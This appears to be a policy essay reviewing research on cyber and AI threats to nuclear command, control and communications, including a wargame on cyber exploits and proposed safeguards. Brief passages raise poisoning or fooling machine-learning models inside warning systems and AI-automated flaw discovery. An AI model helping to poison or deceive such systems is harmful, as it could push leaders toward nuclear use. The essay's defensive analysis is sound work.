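Even a state that keeps AI out of its nuclear systems could face attackers who use it. Avin and Amadae argued that because no computer is perfectly secure, defenders try to make an attack too expensive or too risky to be worth attempting. If AI lowers the attacker's costs, they argued, an unchanged system can go from "effectively secure" to "effectively insecure".

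Avin and Amadae described how a country might carry out such an attack. Its intelligence services could use machine learning to search procurement, budget and trade records for signs of which hardware and software a rival has installed. They could then automate much of the search for flaws in those products, and disguise the eventual intrusion as normal network traffic. Spies and hackers already do all of these things, but AI changes the number of skilled people needed, the scale of the work and perhaps the chance of getting caught. Avin and Amadae applied the same reasoning to people. A rival could, for instance, tailor messages to the officials who vote on nuclear budgets, or tempt potential recruits away with other careers.

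At about the same time, Johnson (2019) argued in *The AI-cyber nexus* that AI-enhanced cyber weapons would increase the risk of inadvertent escalation, meaning a move towards nuclear use that results from actions not meant to cause it. Johnson and Krabill, a graduate student at the Middlebury Institute, expected automation to reduce the labor and skill needed to find weaknesses in well-defended targets, so that even a low-skilled attacker might get through. A missile submarine in port for maintenance could then be exposed to cheap, highly automated attacks, perhaps bought on the black market.

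The prediction about low-skilled attackers looks too strong for NC3. Karasev cited an estimate by experts at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, that Stuxnet cost $100 million to develop. If AI cut that to $10 million, many more governments could afford similar malware, but they would still need to know how the target worked and find a way across the air gap.

The part of the forecast about finding flaws has held up much better. In April 2026 Anthropic, a US AI company, reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic held the model back from general release and gave access to organizations that maintain important software, so they could start fixing the flaws before others found them.

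How far this carries over to nuclear systems depends mostly on access. To look for flaws, a model needs the source code, a copy of the finished program, or at least a way to send the system inputs and see the outputs. Anyone can obtain a commercial operating system, but very few people outside the US government and its contractors can obtain the software in a Minuteman launch center. Karasev warned that upgrades were rapidly eroding the protection this limited access provides. The results with Mythos are therefore most worrying for contractors' office networks, factory equipment and the newer internet-like communications, if those use commercial software.

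Defenders can use the same tools, and the owner of secret software has a head start because it can search the code for flaws first. The head start only helps if the owner can also install the repairs, which is slow for missiles that must stay ready to launch. *Weaponising AI* (2026), an article in the journal Survival, is more pessimistic about the general race between attackers and defenders. It describes adversaries who have no old systems to maintain and are already fielding AI built for attack, and leaves open whether defensive AI can keep up.

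Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker used AI to get into NC3, or that anyone fooled or poisoned a model inside it. Johnson and Krabill acknowledged in 2020 that AI's effect on nuclear security was still "largely theoretical". They mentioned reports of successful cyberattacks on early-warning systems without describing any, and the real hacks they described were of a Jeep and a Tesla. The evidence about what AI can do to ordinary software has become much stronger since then, but there is no comparable public evidence about NC3.

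### Who built on the Chatham House paper?

Later writers share many of Unal and Lewis's concerns, but the footnotes suggest that the two contributed to this line of work rather than started it. Karasev cited their paper twice, both times for the general point that nuclear command has cyber weaknesses, and took his material on AI from other researchers.

Johnson made more use of the Chatham House paper in a later article, *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, about third parties provoking a war between nuclear states. In one note, Johnson writes that an attack on NC3 would be beyond less sophisticated groups but that AI will probably lower the threshold, and refers readers to the paper. The paper's passage on AI does not argue that AI will lower this threshold, so the reference supports at most the first half of the note. Johnson also cites the paper for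 the claim that Minuteman silos are "particularly vulnerable to cyberattacks", without indicating that the claim goes back to Blair's opinion piece and a flaw that had already been repaired.

Johnson and Krabill's article may also draw on the Chatham House paper. Their list of methods ("spoofing, hacking, manipulation, and digital jamming") and their description of a threat to the "integrity" of communications are close to the wording of the paper's summary, but these terms are common in the field.

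Avin and Amadae did not cite Unal and Lewis. They relied on GAO's 2018 audit and the NTI study by Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer for the vulnerability of US military systems. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green had already published a version of their study in 2017, so its main ideas cannot have come from the Chatham House paper, which appeared in January 2018. Some of the resemblance comes from shared reading. Johnson, like Unal and Lewis, cited a 2010 review of automation bias by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. The fear of corrupted information also predates the Chatham House paper. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board warned in 2013 that a cyberattack could make commanders lose trust in their information and in their control of US forces, according to the foreword to NTI's 2018 study.

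More recent work discusses the same dangers. *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI* (Tamburrini, 2023) covers AI-enhanced attacks on nuclear command and the inherent weaknesses of AI in early warning. NTI (2025) interviewed 32 experts for a study prompted by discussions in its scientific advisory group. The group's members were concerned that keeping a human in the loop might be necessary but not sufficient, because AI and other new technologies can make the information that person relies on less trustworthy.

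## How could corrupted information lead to nuclear use, and which safeguards would help?

In different parts of their paper, Unal and Lewis described three ways a cyberattack could lead to nuclear use. Leaders might launch because they believed false data. They might doubt that their own weapons would work and so behave more dangerously. Or an attacker might secretly disable a rival's weapons, leaving both governments overconfident.

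### False data, doubt and overconfidence

False data is most dangerous when a leader has to act before better data arrives. Suppose an attacker makes a warning center show missiles that don't exist. Waiting half an hour would expose the deception, because nothing would land, but a president who decides within ten minutes is protected only by the checks that warning teams can finish in that time. Jon Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, pointed out that there have been hundreds and perhaps thousands of false alarms, some of them during crises, and that none led to a launch. This record is only partly reassuring, because those alarms were accidents, and an attacker could pick the worst moment and try to corrupt the source used to confirm the warning as well.

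A government's doubt about its own forces could do harm even without a false alarm. A government that finds malware in one part of its launch system can't be sure it has found all of it. Unal and Lewis expected such doubt to affect nuclear doctrine and to weaken the confidence of allies who rely on another state's weapons. They said little about why leaders who distrust their weapons would use them. The usual explanation is "use it or lose it," meaning that a leader who expects to lose contact with the missiles soon may launch them while it is still possible. Lindsay considered this not fully rational, because a government that discovers it is weaker than it thought has good reason to negotiate. Panic could still lead it to launch, particularly if it believed it had only hours to find and repair the damage.

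Unal and Lewis discussed the hidden attack in one sentence and cited no source for it. Their reasoning resembles that of *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016), whose journal version they cited elsewhere. A nuclear threat works only if the other side knows about it, but a hack of NC3 has to stay secret to work. Lindsay later ranked this problem as the most dangerous of 21 ways hacking could raise the risk of nuclear war.

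An example with invented numbers shows how a secret cyberattack could lead to war. Two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each. Each thinks it has an even chance of winning a war and expects to lose 200 from nuclear retaliation. War is then worth 50 − 200 = −150 to each, so almost any deal is better. One state now secretly disables the other's launch system. It puts its chance of winning at 95 percent and its expected losses at 5, so war is worth 95 − 5 = 90 to it, and it will refuse any deal that gives it less. The other state still thinks war would be a disaster for both, so it treats the demand for 90 as a bluff. The attacker can't prove otherwise without revealing the hack, and the other state would then repair its system. If war follows and the hack works less well than the attacker believes, the attacker still suffers nuclear retaliation.

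In this case, the time pressure is on the attacker. Lindsay noted that hacked systems change once a war starts, because fighting damages them and crews switch to wartime settings, so the attacker has a reason to strike before it loses access. Giving the victim's leaders longer to decide would help little, because they don't know that anything is wrong. Lindsay thought the danger was greatest when a small nuclear power with weak cyber defenses faces a strong one with excellent hackers, as North Korea faces the United States. He stressed, however, that all 21 scenarios were very unlikely.

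### When a conventional attack looks nuclear

Entanglement adds a danger that Unal and Lewis did not develop. Suppose two nuclear states are fighting a conventional war, and one hacks a center that processes the other's satellite data to hide its own aircraft. The center also handles warnings of nuclear attack. The victim doesn't know the motive and sees only that its nuclear warning has become less reliable, which it would also expect just before a nuclear strike. Lindsay identified three fears that could follow, each a reason to act quickly: that a nuclear strike is coming, that the victim will soon be unable to use its own weapons, and that it will lose its chance to destroy the enemy's weapons first.

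Spying can cause the same confusion, because an intruder who only wants to learn how a network works uses much the same methods as one who plans to disable it. Stuxnet, for example, began as reconnaissance.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming program at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) that how serious this risk is depends on how a state builds its networks. She cites the Chatham House paper among earlier warnings but complains that much of the literature rests on unfounded assumptions about what hackers can do and how leaders would react. If a few hubs serve only nuclear forces, an enemy who can disable them has a reason to strike first. If the hubs also serve conventional forces, an enemy may attack them without intending nuclear escalation. Many small, shared nodes are harder to knock out, but their complexity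 makes accidents more likely. The safest design keeps nuclear networks separate and spreads them over many nodes, but it is also the most expensive and least efficient.

Modern warning networks have many more sensors than before, so blinding one matters less, but they are more exposed in another respect because their data flows into a few large processing centers. Schneider thought an attacker was more likely to manipulate data than to destroy a center, and that manipulation would be more dangerous. Once operators discover that some of their data is false, they may stop trusting any of it. If their forces are already on alert and junior commanders have authority to launch, that confusion could lead to accidental nuclear use.

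### A wargame with 580 players

These are arguments about how leaders might behave, and the best experimental evidence comes from an earlier study, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). Its wargame had 580 players in 115 teams, at sites including the US Naval War College, MIT, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 71 percent of the players were American, and 16 percent described themselves as nuclear experts. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirred up an uprising in a border region and took it over. In the second, it invaded and mobilized its nuclear forces. Playing both took about three hours.

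The researchers randomly gave each team one of four briefings. Some teams learned that they had a cyber exploit that would probably stop their neighbor from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Others learned that the neighbor had the same exploit against them. A third group was told both, and a control group was told neither.

If doubt about one's own forces led directly to nuclear use, the vulnerable teams should have been the quickest to launch. They were not:

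| Team's briefing | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team chose a nuclear attack in the first scenario, but nine of the 97 teams that played the second one did. With about 25 teams in each condition, the gap between 21 and 11 percent is a difference of only two or three teams and could easily be chance. The gap between teams with and without an exploit is less likely to be chance. All nine attacking teams had an exploit, though only about half of all teams did. If having one made no difference, the probability of this would be roughly 1 in 500.

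The players' plans and survey answers suggest that they were overconfident. The briefings described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical language, yet players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. In the second scenario, 82 percent of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92 percent of the teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability. About 30 percent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams that described a plan to disable or destroy the neighbor's nuclear forces, 39 relied on a cyberattack, and 19 of those combined it with other operations, such as air strikes.

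Vulnerability mostly made players more cautious, but some teams tried to protect their deterrent in a dangerous way, by automating the launch decision or handing it to junior commanders. One team planned to let those commanders retaliate with nuclear weapons for a successful cyberattack on NC3. Under that plan, a hack of a shared satellite center might start a nuclear war.

A wargame like this can compare the behavior of teams that differ in one respect, but it can't give the probability of nuclear war. The players risked nothing, faced no live opponent and knew that their first decisions would not affect the second scenario. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one is likely to be. Finally, the teams decided as groups, and one overruled and impeached its head of state for pushing to use nuclear weapons, whereas a US president can order their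 use without anyone's agreement.

More importantly for the Chatham House argument, the game tested an attack on the ability to launch, and no team had to judge a false warning. Its results support the worry about hidden attacks and count against the simplest version of "use it or lose it", but they don't show whether leaders would believe corrupted data. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls on governments and funders to pay for more experimental games about AI and nuclear decisions. A good first step would be a game in which some teams receive a corrupted warning.

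### What Unal and Lewis recommended

More time to decide would help most against false data. Unal and Lewis recommended it but didn't explain how to gain it. A government can't slow an incoming missile, so it has to build forces and command posts that can survive a first strike, which lets its leaders wait for confirmation. Unal and Lewis also wanted more people to share responsibility for the decision, which might prevent one person's mistake but would use up some of the time gained.

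Their second technical remedy was redundancy, including both digital and analog routes for command and control. Malware that corrupts a digital network is unlikely to affect an analog line, while two identical digital links would share the same flaws. Lindsay recommended varied equipment for the same reason, but warned that it is expensive and hard to integrate.

Unal and Lewis also wanted engineers to consider security from the design stage onward, and procurement officials to test whether components give reliable information under stress. This advice is timely because most of the US system is due for replacement. But they saw an obstacle within governments, since an intelligence agency that finds a flaw in widely used software may prefer to save it for an attack rather than tell the manufacturer.

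Exercises would probably cost less than the other remedies. Unal and Lewis insisted that leaders themselves, not their deputies or staff, should practice making decisions with uncertain information and little time. They also wanted officials to tell leaders how far to trust their systems. Given the wargame's results, it may also help to run exercises in which an adviser offers the leader a cyberattack that is supposed to disarm the enemy.

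Cyber hotlines would let a government explain that its hack of a shared satellite was not preparation for a nuclear strike. The other side might not believe this, and a state that had secretly disabled its rival's weapons would be very unlikely to admit it. Visible restraint may be more convincing. Unal and Lewis gave the example of Russia, which canceled air force exercises and planned missile tests after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

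### Should states keep machine learning out?

Avin and Amadae proposed that states keep machine learning out of NC3 and agree not to attack one another's NC3. Their proposal was stricter than that of Unal and Lewis, who had not called for a ban on the technology.

Keeping machine learning out of nuclear command would remove the risk of a poisoned model, though false data could still enter through ordinary software. It would be hard to decide which systems the exclusion should cover, because the processing centers that worried Schneider increasingly use machine learning and serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

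An agreement not to attack faces a bigger problem because hacking depends on deception. Lindsay thought cyber arms control had little credibility because it asks states to promise not to lie. The wargame is also discouraging, since most teams used their exploit in the second scenario even when they were vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Schneider and colleagues suggested a remedy that needs less trust, which is for a state to spread its network over more nodes and links. An attacker then can't be confident that a hack will work and may decide not to try.

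There is also a serious case for using more AI. In NTI's interview study *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (2025), Shaw, Williams and colleagues reported that many specialists expected AI to make warnings more reliable by combining data from more sensors and spotting patterns that people miss. The study concluded that the United States should favor innovation over replacing its Cold War systems with newer versions of the same design, which is close to the opposite of what Avin and Amadae wanted. It also called for a national commission on the subject.

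Shaw and colleagues suggested having several distinct models vote, to guard against errors in any one of them. This works if the models make different mistakes. If three independent models each wrongly report an attack in 1 case out of 100, at least two of them will do so in about 3 cases out of 10,000. If all three were trained on the same corrupted simulator, they may make the same mistake, and voting would not catch it.

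AI could also help to defend networks and the people who run them. Shirley Ann Jackson, a former president of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, described to Shaw and colleagues a "digital immune system". It would include fake online identities, such as those of missile launch officers, to give warning when someone began to target such people. Shaw and colleagues also suggested keeping cryptographic records of a model's training data, which would make later tampering easier to detect but could not show that the original data was true.

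AI could also make software verification much faster by writing the mathematical proofs that a program is free of certain flaws. These proofs take engineers a long time to write by hand, and verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took about 20 person-years. AI-written proofs suit NC3 because a separate program checks each one, so engineers don't have to trust the AI.

A proof covers only the property it states, though. It might show, for example, that no input can make a program crash with a memory error. That would close off a common way of breaking into a command post's computers, but it would not expose a false radar track that arrived in the correct format, and it would reveal little about what a machine-learning model had learned.

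### A human in the loop

Governments have put more of their public effort into a simpler safeguard, promising that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over that decision. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the commander of STRATCOM, told Congress that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions but keep it subordinate to people.

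The US defense authorization act that Biden signed in December 2024 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of messages from command authorities and human action in carrying out a president's decision. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, though the United States and Russia voted against it.

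These commitments are useful because they rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but they do much less to protect a person who receives corrupted information, the gap that worried NTI's advisers. Several specialists whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed worried about "good decisions based on bad information". An attacker might imitate a trusted adviser's voice, or persuade a president that a real attack was fake or that some commanders were disloyal. Even without an attacker, a language model could produce a briefing so polished that the president assumed experts had already checked it.

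The study reports the opinions of specialists, who did not all agree, and it does not test how often such deception would work. But it is hard to dispute that human control alone is not enough, since people made every decision in the wargame, including all nine nuclear attacks. An effective pledge would have to cover the information as well as the person, for instance by ruling out a launch based on a warning that only one AI model had interpreted.
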